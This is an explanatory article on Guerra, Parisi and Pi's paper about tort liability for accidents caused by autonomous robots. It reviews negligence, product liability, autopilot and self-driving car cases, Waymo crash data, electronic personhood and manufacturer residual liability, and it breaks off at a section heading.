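# Guerra, Parisi and Pi's "Liability for Robots I: Legal Challenges" (2022)

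## The paper and the accident law it starts from

*Liability for Robots I* (2021), by Alice Guerra, Francesco Parisi and Daniel Pi, is a thirteen-page article on tort law, which lets an injured person claim compensation for a civil wrong. It deals with accidents that a robot causes by its own decision. The authors worry that such an accident may leave the victim with nobody to sue, because no person was careless and no part of the machine was defective.

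When the article came out, Guerra was an economist at the University of Bologna, Parisi held posts in law at the University of Minnesota and in economics at Bologna, and Pi worked at the University of Maine's law school. The *Journal of Institutional Economics* received their manuscript in May 2021 and published it online on 25 November 2021. The print version is in volume 18, issue 3 (2022), pages 331 to 343, so citations give either year.

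A companion article, *Liability for robots II* (Guerra, Parisi and Pi, 2021), followed online four days later. The first article sets out the legal problem and surveys how the law treats robots already in use, from autopilots to surgical machines. The second builds a mathematical model and uses it to defend a rule that Guerra, Parisi and Pi propose, manufacturer residual liability. Guerra and Pi's earlier draft, *Tort Law for Robots* (2015), which also circulated as "Tort Law for Robot Actors", had already adapted the standard economic model of accidents to a machine that acts in a person's place. Parisi's 2021 conference version, *Liability for Robots*, still covered the problem and the proposed rule in one paper.

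### One crash and four doctrines

Suppose a bakery's delivery driver turns across a junction and hits a cyclist, who breaks a leg. Under **negligence**, the cyclist can recover damages from the driver only by showing that the driver failed to take due care, for example by reading a message or taking the turn too fast. Due care is the care a reasonable person would have taken at that junction, and a driver who took that care owes nothing, however bad the injury.

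**Strict liability** removes that question. The driver would pay for the injury because their driving caused it, even if they could prove they had driven slowly and attentively.

**Product liability** concerns defects in the van rather than the driver's conduct. If the brakes failed because a factory worker fitted one brake line badly, the van has a manufacturing defect, meaning that it departs from its own blueprint. A design defect is a fault in the blueprint itself, such as a brake line that rubs against the wheel arch until it splits in every van of that model. The cyclist has a claim against the manufacturer in both cases.

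Under **vicarious liability**, an employer is liable for a wrong that an employee commits on the job, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised the employee well. The bakery is vicariously liable only if its driver did something wrong.

Now suppose the driver is careful, the van has no defect, and the cyclist skids on wet leaves into its path in a way no one could reasonably have prevented. With neither negligence nor a defect, the victim goes uncompensated, and Guerra and colleagues take this result as the baseline for their whole inquiry. That baseline applies where liability for road accidents depends on fault. German law, by contrast, makes a vehicle's keeper pay for injuries to others largely regardless of fault, so a cyclist there would have a claim.

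### Care, activity level and residual loss

A lawyer looking at the cyclist's case asks who should bear the loss. An economist also asks which rule would have led everyone to behave so that fewer such losses occur, because moving a loss from one person to another does not make it smaller. Guerra and colleagues follow the economic approach, taking the aim of tort law to be minimizing the social cost of accidents, which includes the effort people put into avoiding them.

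In the companion article, Guerra and colleagues write down the conventional version of that cost, before any robot enters:

*wz* · *p*(*x*, *y*) · *L* + *wx* + *zy*

Here *x* is the driver's **care** (the precaution taken on each trip) and *w* is the driver's **activity level** (the number of trips). The cyclist's care and activity level are *y* and *z*. The probability of an accident, *p*, falls as either party takes more care, and *L* is the loss if an accident happens. The first term is the expected harm, and the other two are the cost of precaution. Care is efficient when a little more of it would cost as much as the harm it would prevent.

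In an invented example, a crash costs $100,000, and the chance of one is 3 in 100,000 each time the van takes the junction at normal speed. The expected harm is $3 a trip. Slowing down costs the driver $1 in time and cuts the chance to 1 in 100,000. That reduces the expected harm by $2, so due care requires slowing down. Crawling through at walking pace would cost another $4 and could save at most $1 more, so due care doesn't require it. The remaining $1 a trip is the **residual loss**, the cost of accidents that happen even though everyone took due care.

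Who bears that dollar of residual loss affects how much people drive. Each careful trip costs society $2 beyond the fuel, one dollar in time and one in residual loss. Under negligence, a careful driver bears only the first dollar, so they will make a trip to the bakery that is worth $1.50 to them even though it costs society $2. Under strict liability, the driver bears both dollars and doesn't make the trip. But a cyclist who can count on full compensation then has less financial reason to fit lights or choose a quieter route. The economist Steven Shavell set out this trade-off in 1980. It has no neat solution with two parties, because only the one who bears the residual loss has a reason to cut back.

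### What the authors count as a robot

Both people in that model respond to the prospect of paying, but the threat of liability cannot deter a robot in the driver's place because it has no wealth or liberty to lose. In the companion article, Guerra and colleagues go further and hold that negligence has no meaning for a robot, because it executes an algorithm rather than choosing how careful to be. The chance of an error depends on the algorithm's quality, which depends on the manufacturer's spending on research. To be useful, the threat of liability has to reach a person: the manufacturer, the operator who uses the robot, or the potential victim.

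Guerra, Parisi and Pi distinguish robots from tools by whether the machine replaces the user's judgment. They take this distinction from Richard Duda and Edward Shortliffe, whose 1983 article in *Science* separated computer programs that aid a human choice from systems that rival or replace the expert who makes it. They also draw on the systems theorist Rahmatian, who held that mechanisation saves labour, while automation also takes over decisions. For example, power steering makes a van easier to turn but leaves the driver to decide when to turn it. A self-driving van decides when a gap in traffic is wide enough, and the person who told it to go home has little control over how it gets there.

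According to the paper, two more features set robots apart. They learn in use, adjusting to their circumstances and their own mistakes. As they become more skilled, they also become harder for people to understand, so an operator is poorly placed to overrule them and often unwise to try. This is awkward for negligence law, because taking care may mean leaving the machine alone.

These features do not always occur together. Guerra and colleagues name a gyroscopic wing leveller of 1909 as the earliest robot flight system, but it did not learn, and people could understand how it worked. In all their examples, though, a machine makes a decision that a person would otherwise have made. A footnote also conflates machine learning with genetic programming, in which variants of a program compete and the best are copied with small changes. Most machine learning does not work that way.

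The companion article more clearly defines what Guerra and colleagues call a robot tort, in which a decision by the robot must have caused the harm. A robot surgeon that mistakes healthy tissue for a tumour and removes it commits a robot tort, but a car that hits a pedestrian because its brakes failed does not, whether a person or a robot was driving. The article also assumes an operator who keeps some control, if only by maintaining the robot, heeding its warnings and keeping it out of bad weather. It doesn't cover machines that need no human at all.

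### Matthias's responsibility gap

Guerra, Parisi and Pi call the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for a robot's accident the "responsibility gap", a term coined by Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel. In his 2004 article *The responsibility gap*, Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be free to choose among alternatives. With an ordinary device, the operating manual passes control from maker to user because it lists what the device will do. Someone who burns down the house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because no one expects a candle to explode.

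A machine that learns disrupts this handover, because its rules of behaviour change after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that a company misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings to suit the building's traffic, and that nobody could have predicted this wait. A system that learns by trial and error has to make errors to improve, and its designers must permit them, so the wait is not a bug in the usual sense.

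Matthias describes the responsibility gap as the growing class of cases in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. Society can either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

He describes the loss of control as a matter of degree. A programmer can inspect every line of conventional code, but someone who trains a neural network can only probe it with test cases, and if the network keeps learning in service, earlier tests no longer describe it. With genetic programming, the machine writes the program. By this scale, a network that its makers train once and then freeze is opaque but stays as they tested it, so the case for a gap is weaker there than for the lift.

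Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the article, but his argument fits moral responsibility better. Blame and negligence both presuppose that someone could have done otherwise, but strict liability doesn't, so a legislature can order a manufacturer to pay for harm it could not foresee. This closes the legal gap even if the moral one stays open. Matthias also accepts that some losses are nobody's fault. When a technician steering a Mars vehicle from Earth loses it in a sandstorm, for example, nobody is responsible and society absorbs the cost through taxes or insurance. Guerra and colleagues likewise treat the gap as a practical question of who should pay and how having to pay would affect their behavior.

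### Whether machines cause fewer accidents

Despite these difficulties, Guerra and colleagues welcome robots. They expect machine error to do society drastically less harm than human negligence, but they give no figures. If they are right, a rule that sped up the switch to machines would prevent accidents even if it made no robot safer, and a rule that scared off manufacturers or buyers would do harm.

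Driverless taxis now provide a test. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues studied Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving car project. They analyzed 56.7 million miles driven through January 2025 with no one behind the wheel. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports that US regulators require and built a human benchmark from police-reported crashes and state mileage data, matched by vehicle type, road type and location.

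Waymo had statistically significantly lower rates of crashes with any reported injury, crashes with an airbag deployment, and crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes with a reported injury were 96% rarer (95% confidence interval 87 to 99%) and those with an airbag deployment were 91% rarer (76 to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also rarer. Waymo did not do significantly worse in any of the eleven crash types.

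These researchers work for the company whose cars they assessed, so an outside check is useful. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger did one in *Rise of the machines* (2026) for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund. They read the incident reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The driverless rate was 68% lower overall, 76% lower in Phoenix and only 35% lower in San Francisco. Waymo supplied the mileage, so the check is not wholly independent, but it used a different method and also found a lower crash rate for the driverless cars.

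The injury figures call for more caution because a taxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to hurt, and 31 of those 64 crashes involved an empty Waymo. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, calculated how empty cars affect comparisons of severity, using crashes from all the American operators that file reports. Someone was injured in 66% of the human crashes and 28% of the driverless ones. The share was 44% among driverless cars with people in them, so empty seats account for about 42% of the apparent gap. The data still show very little about deaths. Teoh and colleagues counted no fatal Waymo crash, but the human rate in their tables would produce only about one over that distance.

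None of these studies quite measures the robot torts that Guerra and colleagues discuss. A crash counts against Waymo even when another driver rear-ends a stationary Waymo car. Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo vehicle the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes and possibly in five more, or about 0.2 per million miles at most. Those ten crashes are the closest in the data to robot torts, but Teoh and colleagues based their judgment on narratives the operators wrote. There is also no matching count of crashes caused by human negligence for comparison.

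The human benchmark also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A crash rate below that average is good for public safety, but the standard in negligence law is a reasonable driver. Teoh and colleagues also warn that crashing less often than humans do does not make a car "safe".

The data cover only Waymo's fleet, on ordinary streets in a few cities, and exclude freeways. Waymo had driven 170.7 million such miles by the end of 2025, three times what Kusano and colleagues analysed. Its competitors publish too little mileage for anyone to calculate their crash rates. Guerra, Parisi and Pi's optimism has held up well for Waymo's fleet, but they were optimistic about robots in general, and crash rates for taxis are no evidence about surgical robots or drones.

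## Why negligence and product liability can leave a victim without a claim

Guerra and colleagues never set out their argument step by step, but it rests on three premises:

1. An operator who reasonably relies on a robot is not negligent.
2. A manufacturer is liable only if the robot has a defect.
3. A robot is not defective merely because its makers failed to foresee every circumstance it might meet.

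If all three hold, the victim of an accident that nobody foresaw has no one to sue and bears the loss.

The third premise depends on what Guerra and colleagues call a **design limitation**, in which a robot encounters something new and behaves in a way nobody wanted. Their examples are a self-driving car whose software could not account for an unusually slippery stretch of road, or for a street that teenagers use for drag racing. Machine learning is prone to such failures. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* that a trained system relies on statistical patterns in its training data and often does badly when conditions differ even slightly from that data. A vision system, for example, may fail to recognize a familiar object in new lighting or against a new background.

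### The slippery road

Suppose a woman is riding in a self-driving car. Water from a spring has seeped across a bend in the road and made it much slicker than it looks. The car brakes for a pedestrian early enough to stop easily on ordinary wet asphalt, but it slides and hits him.

To sue her for negligence, he has to name something that a careful person in her position would have done differently. She had maintained the car and installed its updates, it gave her no warning, and she could see no more of the water than its cameras could. Grabbing the wheel would have been risky. He could name something if she had known about the spring, or had set out in weather that the manual told her to avoid. Guerra and colleagues accept that simply switching on the automatic mode could be negligent in some conditions.

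The pedestrian can recover from the manufacturer only if he shows that the car was defective. It matched its blueprint, so it has no manufacturing defect. For a design defect, American courts usually ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided or reduced a foreseeable risk. Guerra and colleagues argue that a manufacturer would not be liable under conventional product liability for leaving this particular bend out of the software. The pedestrian therefore has to pay for his broken hip himself.

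That last step is weaker than it looks, because every engineer knows that some bends are slippery, even if nobody could list them all in advance. The pedestrian's lawyer would argue that the car should have been able to sense poor grip and slow down in time, not that its software lacked a fact about this road. Guerra and colleagues also want liability rules that push manufacturers to build cars that learn about such hazards and warn other cars, which suggests a second argument. If another car had already slipped there, and sharing that information was cheap and practicable, a lawyer could argue that the lack of such sharing was a design defect.

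European law gives the pedestrian a different argument. Fernández Llorca and colleagues, most of whom work at the European Commission's research centre, say the EU test is whether a product is as safe as the public is entitled to expect. The pedestrian could argue that people expect a self-driving car to cope with a wet bend, without having to propose a better design.

Victims may also struggle to prove their claims. Fernández Llorca and colleagues examined hypothetical accidents involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in schools. Even assuming that the manufacturer had handed over its documents, training data and logs, they found that an expert would face serious obstacles in showing a defect or tracing the harm to it. A victim may therefore lose even when the law entitles him to compensation. The three premises strictly cover only accidents that no reasonable design would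 have prevented, but in practice the group without compensation is probably larger.

### Autopilots

Aviation has the longest record of machines taking over human decisions, and its accident victims usually have someone to sue. Guerra and colleagues report that airlines pay for accidents that autopilots cause, while manufacturers rarely do. Early on, manufacturers protected themselves with disclaimers and warnings, and built up favorable precedents by fighting claims instead of settling. Guerra and colleagues say that federal approval of an autopilot now makes it hard to argue that the manufacturer should have foreseen the danger. The pilot must also watch the autopilot and override it when it becomes unsafe.

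That duty means the first premise is often false in a cockpit. Federal regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft, and the rules for approving autopilots assume that a person can step in. Elish and Hwang (2015), in *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, a history of automation written for the research institute Data & Society, cite federal guidance for small aircraft. Under that guidance, an autopilot must leave the pilot three seconds to correct a malfunction while climbing, cruising or descending, and one second while maneuvering or approaching to land.

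Courts can also blame pilots for leaving the autopilot off. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), a small plane crashed in the turbulence behind a large jet. The court blamed the pilot for not switching on the autopilot, which would have corrected for the turbulence. Unlike the woman in the car, an airline pilot has the training to make these judgments and an employer that can pay when they go wrong.

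The paper's legal history is less reliable than its general account. Guerra and colleagues write that the early autopilot cases applied strict liability and cite *Nelson v. American Airlines* as establishing that airlines are liable.

In March 1961, an American Airlines crew levelled off near 27,000 feet and engaged the autopilot's altitude hold. The autopilot overcorrected, the nose dropped, and the jolt threw a passenger, Marion Nelson, about the cabin. The altitude hold had also given trouble the day before, and the airline had replaced a component without knowing the cause. A trial judge found that the airline had not been careless.

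In *Nelson v. American Airlines, Inc* (1968), the California Court of Appeal reversed that decision, but on the basis of negligence. It applied res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a court infer negligence without proof of a particular careless act. The accident must be of a kind that does not ordinarily happen without negligence, the defendant must have had exclusive control of whatever caused it, and the victim must not have contributed to it. To rebut the inference, the airline had to show either that the accident had a definite cause that did not involve its own carelessness or that it had taken proper care in every respect. It could do neither because it called no witness from the ground crew. Nelson's lawyers also argued for strict liability under a California statute on carriers, but the court refused to consider that argument because nobody had raised it at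 trial.

Guerra and colleagues may have taken their reading of *Nelson* from Elish and Hwang, whom they cite and who present it as a case of strict liability. If *Nelson* had imposed strict liability, it would offer a model for paying victims of robot accidents when nobody was careless. An inference of negligence helps only when the accident itself suggests that someone was careless. It can help when a plane dives the day after a repair, which suggests a bad repair, but not when a car slides on hidden water, which doesn't indicate whether anyone was careless.

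The paper's other early case is *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta Corporation*, which it cites as *Goldsmith v. Martin* and places in volume 221 of the *Federal Supplement* instead of volume 211. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland decided the case in 1962. It arose from an Allegheny Airlines flight that hit a Pennsylvania mountain in December 1959. The families of four crew members sued the aircraft's manufacturer and Bendix, which made the autopilot. According to Elish and Hwang, the families argued that the crew had knocked an unguarded switch without noticing, and the claim against Bendix failed because its manual warned of that danger. The case shows how warnings protect a manufacturer, but it isn't a robot tort because nobody blamed a decision by the autopilot.

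Guerra and colleagues also overstate the protection that federal approval gives when they write that direct regulation "pre-empts tort liability". A lawsuit over a fatal Cessna crash in 2005 tested a similar defense. In 2016 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that federal aviation law does not bar state design-defect claims in general. The trial judge then dismissed the claims against the engine maker Lycoming, a division of Avco, ruling that they conflicted with federal requirements (Hoffman 2017). The appeals court rejected that ruling too in October 2018, in an opinion reprinted in the *Appendix* (2019) to Avco's Supreme Court petition. Federal approval can therefore be good evidence that a design was reasonable, but it does not automatically end the case.

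Some claims over autopilots do succeed. In *Federal Insurance Co. v. Piper Aircraft Corp.*, another federal appeals court upheld a jury's verdict against an aircraft manufacturer after evidence that the plane's autopilot had malfunctioned while disengaging. Elish and Hwang think such verdicts are rare because crashes destroy the evidence, and they expect a victim with physical evidence to win. If they are right, manufacturers have done well in court as much because evidence was missing as because of legal doctrine. Driverless cars keep detailed logs, so their manufacturers may not have the same advantage.

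### Surgical and factory robots

With most surgical robots, a person makes the decisions. With Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci system, for example, the surgeon works the controls and robotic arms carry out the movements. When something goes wrong, a patient can sue the surgeon for malpractice, which is negligence by a professional. The patient can also sue the manufacturer for a defect or inadequate warnings.

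Guerra and colleagues take these theories from a 2012 survey by Jessica Allain, which also lists vicarious liability. They mention vicarious liability only in passing, and it wouldn't give the victim a claim either, because a surgeon who reasonably follows a machine's bad recommendation has done nothing wrong that the hospital could be liable for.

Allain's survey also covers the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a manufacturer that properly warns the doctor does not normally have to warn the patient. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (2017), the Washington Supreme Court considered whether warning the surgeon was enough when a hospital had bought the machine and decided who could use it. Fred Taylor had suffered complications after a surgeon removed his prostate with Intuitive's da Vinci robot. As the law firm Horty Springer (2017) recounts, the surgeon and the hospital settled,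 and a jury then found for Intuitive. The Supreme Court threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital. According to a summary on JD Supra, the ruling exposes manufacturers of "unavoidably unsafe products" to strict liability if they fail to warn.

Guerra and colleagues call the case *Taylor* in their text and *Thomas* in a footnote; *Taylor* is correct. They cite it as an example of litigation about operator error, and write in the footnote that the court had to decide whether the surgeon or the manufacturer was liable. But the surgeon was out of the case by the time of the appeal, which was mainly about the manufacturer's warnings. Those warnings would do little for the victim of a design limitation, since a manufacturer can hardly warn of a danger that nobody foresaw.

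The problem is less severe with factory robots, because an injured worker can usually claim workers' compensation, which pays regardless of fault but generally bars a lawsuit against the employer.

### Self-driving cars

Guerra and colleagues argue both for and against suing the manufacturer of a self-driving car. In favor, they argue that driving software is part of the car, like its brakes. They rely on *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), in which a federal appeals court held that manufacturers must design cars to reduce injuries in a collision. They think this duty extends naturally to software that can avoid the collision. That is reasonable, but *Larsen* concerned a steering column that struck the driver in a head-on crash. The court was considering how well a car protects people once a crash has begun, and had no reason to consider who is liable for an unforeseen hazard.

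"Liability for Robots I" also cites litigation over Toyotas that allegedly accelerated on their own, and says that "the plaintiffs were granted recovery". The ruling it cites let part of a case go to trial and awarded nothing. Ida St. John, aged 83, was driving a 2005 Camry in Georgia when it crashed in April 2009. She testified that the car had sped up by itself, and Toyota suggested that she had pressed the wrong pedal. Judge James Selna of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed the claims of negligence and of a manufacturing defect in *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices* (2013). He let the claims of a design defect and a failure to warn go to trial because there were "triable issues of fact" (quoted in Claims Journal, 2013). Toyota had agreed to pay about $1.6 billion in related cases, but those were about economic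 losses such as the cars' reduced value.

The ruling may still help victims who cannot find the faulty line of code to reach a jury. According to a summary by the legal research service Midpage, Selna held that Georgia law did not require the plaintiff to identify one precise defect when there was evidence of a malfunction and the car could not record its own failures. He did exclude testimony about a particular software bug that the expert could have tested for but had not. This argument only works if there is evidence of a malfunction, so it would not help a victim of the car on the slippery bend, which behaved as its designers intended.

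The case for suing the operator is that automation has come in small steps. Electric starters, automatic transmissions, power steering, cruise control and anti-lock brakes each took over part of the driver's work, and none of them excused the driver from liability. Guerra and colleagues reason that traditional doctrine still supports holding the operator liable as long as that person controls when the car drives itself. This reasoning suits a driver who must watch the road while the car steers, but it fits badly once the car no longer needs watching, and a passenger in a driverless taxi controls little more than the destination.

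Neither side of this debate finds the pedestrian a claim, because he would still have to show a defect or carelessness.

When the paper appeared, American legislators had mostly avoided the issue. The federal government left liability to the states, and a Tennessee statute required courts to apply product liability law, common law "or other applicable federal or state law". Guerra and colleagues concluded that tort law was "a blank slate" on self-driving cars. That phrase describes the lack of decided cases better than the law itself, because courts can apply negligence and product liability to a new machine without waiting for a statute. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that such general legal principles can already handle new technology and that legislators should mostly leave them alone.

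### What has changed since 2021

American juries have begun to decide who is liable for crashes involving automated driving, though so far mainly for cars that need a watchful driver. Two California juries sided with Tesla in 2023 in lawsuits over Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. In July 2025 a trial began in Miami that Gitlin (2025), in *Experts lay into Tesla safety in federal autopilot trial*, described as the first of its kind in a federal court. A driver using Autopilot had reached for a dropped phone, and his Tesla had run through a junction in Key Largo and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

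The jury held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and it ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it punitive damages. According to the website AI Standard of Care, Tesla called the verdict wrong and sought to have it overturned or to get a new trial. The verdict shows that a manufacturer can be held liable even when the driver was careless. It does not test the three premises, because the jury found both the driver and Tesla at fault.

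The European Union has changed its law more directly, with a new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) that expressly treats software as a product. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. They can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They must also presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

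These rules address the problems of proof that Fernández Llorca and colleagues described, but the victim's claim still depends on a defect. A manufacturer can also generally escape liability by showing that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so cars sold before then remain under the 1985 directive.

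In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for people suing for negligence to obtain evidence and to prove that the defendant's fault led to the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Each country's own law therefore still governs negligence claims.

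Guerra and colleagues do not mention that Britain had already adopted a fuller solution. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of an automated vehicle must compensate people injured in an accident that the vehicle causes while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove carelessness or a defect, so the pedestrian on the slippery bend would have a claim.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 keeps that rule and adds a system for authorizing self-driving vehicles, with a safety standard based on careful and competent human drivers. It also protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how an authorized car drives itself. The government has planned to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027. An insurer that has paid a victim can recover the money from whoever was responsible for the accident. If that was the manufacturer, the burden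 of proving a defect falls on the insurer.

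## Who should pay when nobody was careless

When nobody was careless and the car had no defect, the law can compensate the pedestrian on the slippery bend only by making someone pay anyway. In "Liability for Robots I", Guerra, Parisi and Pi discuss making the robot liable and setting money aside for its victims. They prefer to make the manufacturer pay, and they defend that choice in the companion article.

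### Electronic personhood

A company can own property, sign contracts and be sued, although it isn't human. **Electronic personhood** would give some robots a similar status. The pedestrian would sue the car, which would pay for his broken hip out of assets held in its own name.

Guerra and colleagues take the details of how this would work from two Italian legal scholars, Andrea Bertolini and Francesca Episcopo. A robot's backers would have to register it, publish information about it, give it a minimum amount of capital and perhaps insure it. A victim would then have one obvious defendant instead of having to work out whether the programmer, the seller or the owner was responsible. The people who built and ran the robot could hold shares in it and divide its earnings and losses in proportion.

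Horst Eidenmüller, a law professor at Oxford, goes further and argues that smart robots should soon be able to own property and make contracts. He thinks robots appear to act intentionally and to understand the consequences, and he points out that nobody, including the manufacturer, can fully foresee what a learning robot will do. Bertolini and Episcopo, in *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?* (2022), reject arguments like the first, which rest on what robots are, but accept arguments based on legal need. They see nothing in today's robots that obliges the law to treat them as persons, but they think a legislature could reasonably grant that status to a particular class of robot, as it does to companies.

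As Guerra and colleagues recognize, the threat of liability still would not deter the robot, so taking its assets would compensate the victim without making the robot more careful. Courts would also have to judge a machine by ideas the law developed for people, such as willfulness, foreseeability and good faith.

As Bertolini and Episcopo observe, a human or a company must also supply the robot's capital unless the robot earns money, and if it charges for its work, its users are paying. They conclude that personhood would mainly serve to cap liability, which insurance or a statutory limit could do as well. Suppose a manufacturer gives each car $50,000 and the pedestrian's injury costs $80,000. If he can sue only the car, he cannot recover the other $30,000, however rich the manufacturer is.

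Guerra and colleagues leave the question open. They call for research into whether giving robots assets could create useful incentives, and add that a robot could have assets attached to it without necessarily becoming a legal person.

### What legislatures did with the idea

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) was more tentative about electronic personhood than Guerra and colleagues suggest when they write that Parliament "has proposed" it. Members asked the European Commission to study six options for compensating victims of robots. Electronic personhood came last, and was meant for the most sophisticated robots in "the long run". The other options involved compulsory insurance, compensation funds, limited liability for those who contributed to the funds, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. Members also stated that for the time being responsibility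 "must lie with a human and not a robot". In an annex on what the future liability law should contain, they asked for insurance and a fund but did not include electronic persons.

Pagallo (2018) reports in *Apples, oranges, robots* that a group of AI and robotics experts published an open letter against even this cautious suggestion in April 2018, and that the Commission did not mention the idea when it announced its plans for AI later that month.

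The Parliament itself then dropped the idea. In October 2020 it adopted *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. It declared that "it is not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems", because the harm they do nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It wanted strict liability for the operators of high-risk autonomous systems instead, reasoning that an operator controls a risk much as a car owner does.

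That vote took place seven months before the *Journal of Institutional Economics* received Guerra and colleagues' manuscript, but they cite only the 2017 resolution, so readers could easily think that the Parliament still favored the idea. Bertolini and Episcopo do discuss the 2020 resolution and call its rejection of personhood too broad. They argue that corporate personhood is useful even though lawyers could describe everything a company does as a bundle of contracts. That is a fair criticism of the Parliament's reasoning, but it doesn't identify a robot that needs the status. Their most concrete candidate is software that trades on capital markets, which is quite different from a car that breaks someone's hip.

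Guerra and colleagues say that personhood for robots had never reached the legislative stage in the United States. State legislatures have since begun to forbid it. Idaho was first, in 2022, with a provision, reprinted in *Idaho Legislation*, that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals and inanimate objects but does not affect existing companies. North Dakota's ban became law in April 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023). The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities from granting or recognizing legal personhood for a list of things that includes AI, bodies of water, plants and the weather.

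More bills followed. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), an opinion essay in The Regulatory Review that criticizes such laws for having no expiry date. In late April a Tennessee bill was awaiting the governor's signature, according to AI Law Wiki (2026), and legislators had also introduced bills in Ohio, Missouri, South Carolina and Washington. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged Utah's law in court.

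Some of this has little to do with accidents. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes Cody Maynard, who introduced the Oklahoma bill, as saying that AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would". But The Regulatory Review reports that Maynard also wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". This is the same worry as with the $50,000 car and the $80,000 injury, and it has persuaded legislators more readily than Eidenmüller's argument has.

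The paper's only example of a robot with anything like official standing is also weak. Guerra and colleagues write that a Hong Kong venture capital fund put a robot called Vital on its board in 2014 and gave it a vote, and they imply that Hong Kong recognized it as a person. Vital was a computer program that analyzed life-science companies for the fund, Deep Knowledge Ventures. They also quote a description of Vital as a board member "with observer status", and a board observer normally attends meetings without voting. Hong Kong law allows only humans and, in some private companies, other companies to be directors, so the fund could not make the program a director, however much weight it gave Vital's analysis.

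### Setting money aside

Guerra and colleagues also suggest arrangements that don't require personhood. The simplest is a bond, or money in escrow, for any robot likely to hurt third parties. A share of the robot's earnings could go automatically into the same pool, so a busier robot would build up more cover. If a claim exceeded the pool, the manufacturer or the operator would pay the rest, so the pedestrian with the $80,000 injury would collect $50,000 from the pool and $30,000 from one of them.

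Pagallo compares such pools to the Roman *peculium*, a sum that the head of a household entrusted to an enslaved person to trade with. Roman law treated the enslaved person as a thing, but people who did business with him could claim payment from that fund. Pagallo argues that registers, insurance and funds of this kind can likewise make robots answerable in business without making them legal persons. The American bans seem to allow these arrangements too, since money set aside for victims need not belong to the robot.

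A pool guarantees payment, but its effect on safety depends on who funds it and who pays the excess. If the manufacturer posts the bond and gets back whatever victims don't claim, it gains from making a safer robot. If the money comes out of the operator's earnings, the operator has a reason to use the robot less, but the manufacturer has no direct reason to improve it. Guerra and colleagues do not say which arrangement they would choose.

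Under their other suggestion, which they call more ambitious, investors would own robots as they own companies, and each robot would operate for profit. Safe and efficient robots would earn more and attract more capital, while dangerous ones would lose money and disappear. The manufacturer would no longer carry the risk, because investors would judge which robots were worth backing.

This depends on investors losing money whenever their robot hurts someone. Shareholders in an ordinary company can lose only what they put in. If a company with $50,000 owns a robot that can do $5 million of damage, its investors have little reason to pay for precautions against the worst accidents. Pagallo recounts a similar objection to electronic persons, that owners can take money out of a robot's account as easily as they put it in. Compulsory insurance would help, provided the insurer could tell safe robots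 from dangerous ones and charge accordingly.

### Manufacturer residual liability

Under **manufacturer residual liability**, the operator and the victim each bear losses that their own carelessness causes, and the manufacturer pays when both were careful. The victim does not have to show that the robot had a defect. Guerra and colleagues set out four cases:

| Operator | Victim | Who bears the loss |
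|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | Manufacturer |
| Careless | Careful | Operator |
| Careful | Careless | Victim |
| Careless | Careless | Operator, victim or both, depending on the local negligence rule |

On the slippery bend, the woman in the car and the pedestrian were both careful, so the manufacturer pays for the hip. If she had ignored a warning from the car, she would pay. If he had run into the road without looking, he would bear the loss. If both had been careless, the result would depend on which of three negligence rules the jurisdiction used. Under simple negligence, she would pay for everything. Under contributory negligence, his carelessness would bar his claim. Under comparative negligence, they would share the loss according to how careless each was.

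In the model, the choice among those three rules does not affect incentives. An operator who expects pedestrians to be careful pays nothing if he is careful too, but risks bearing the whole loss if he is careless. A pedestrian who expects operators to be careful is in the same position. Both therefore take due care, and the manufacturer bears the residual loss.

#### How much the manufacturer spends on safety

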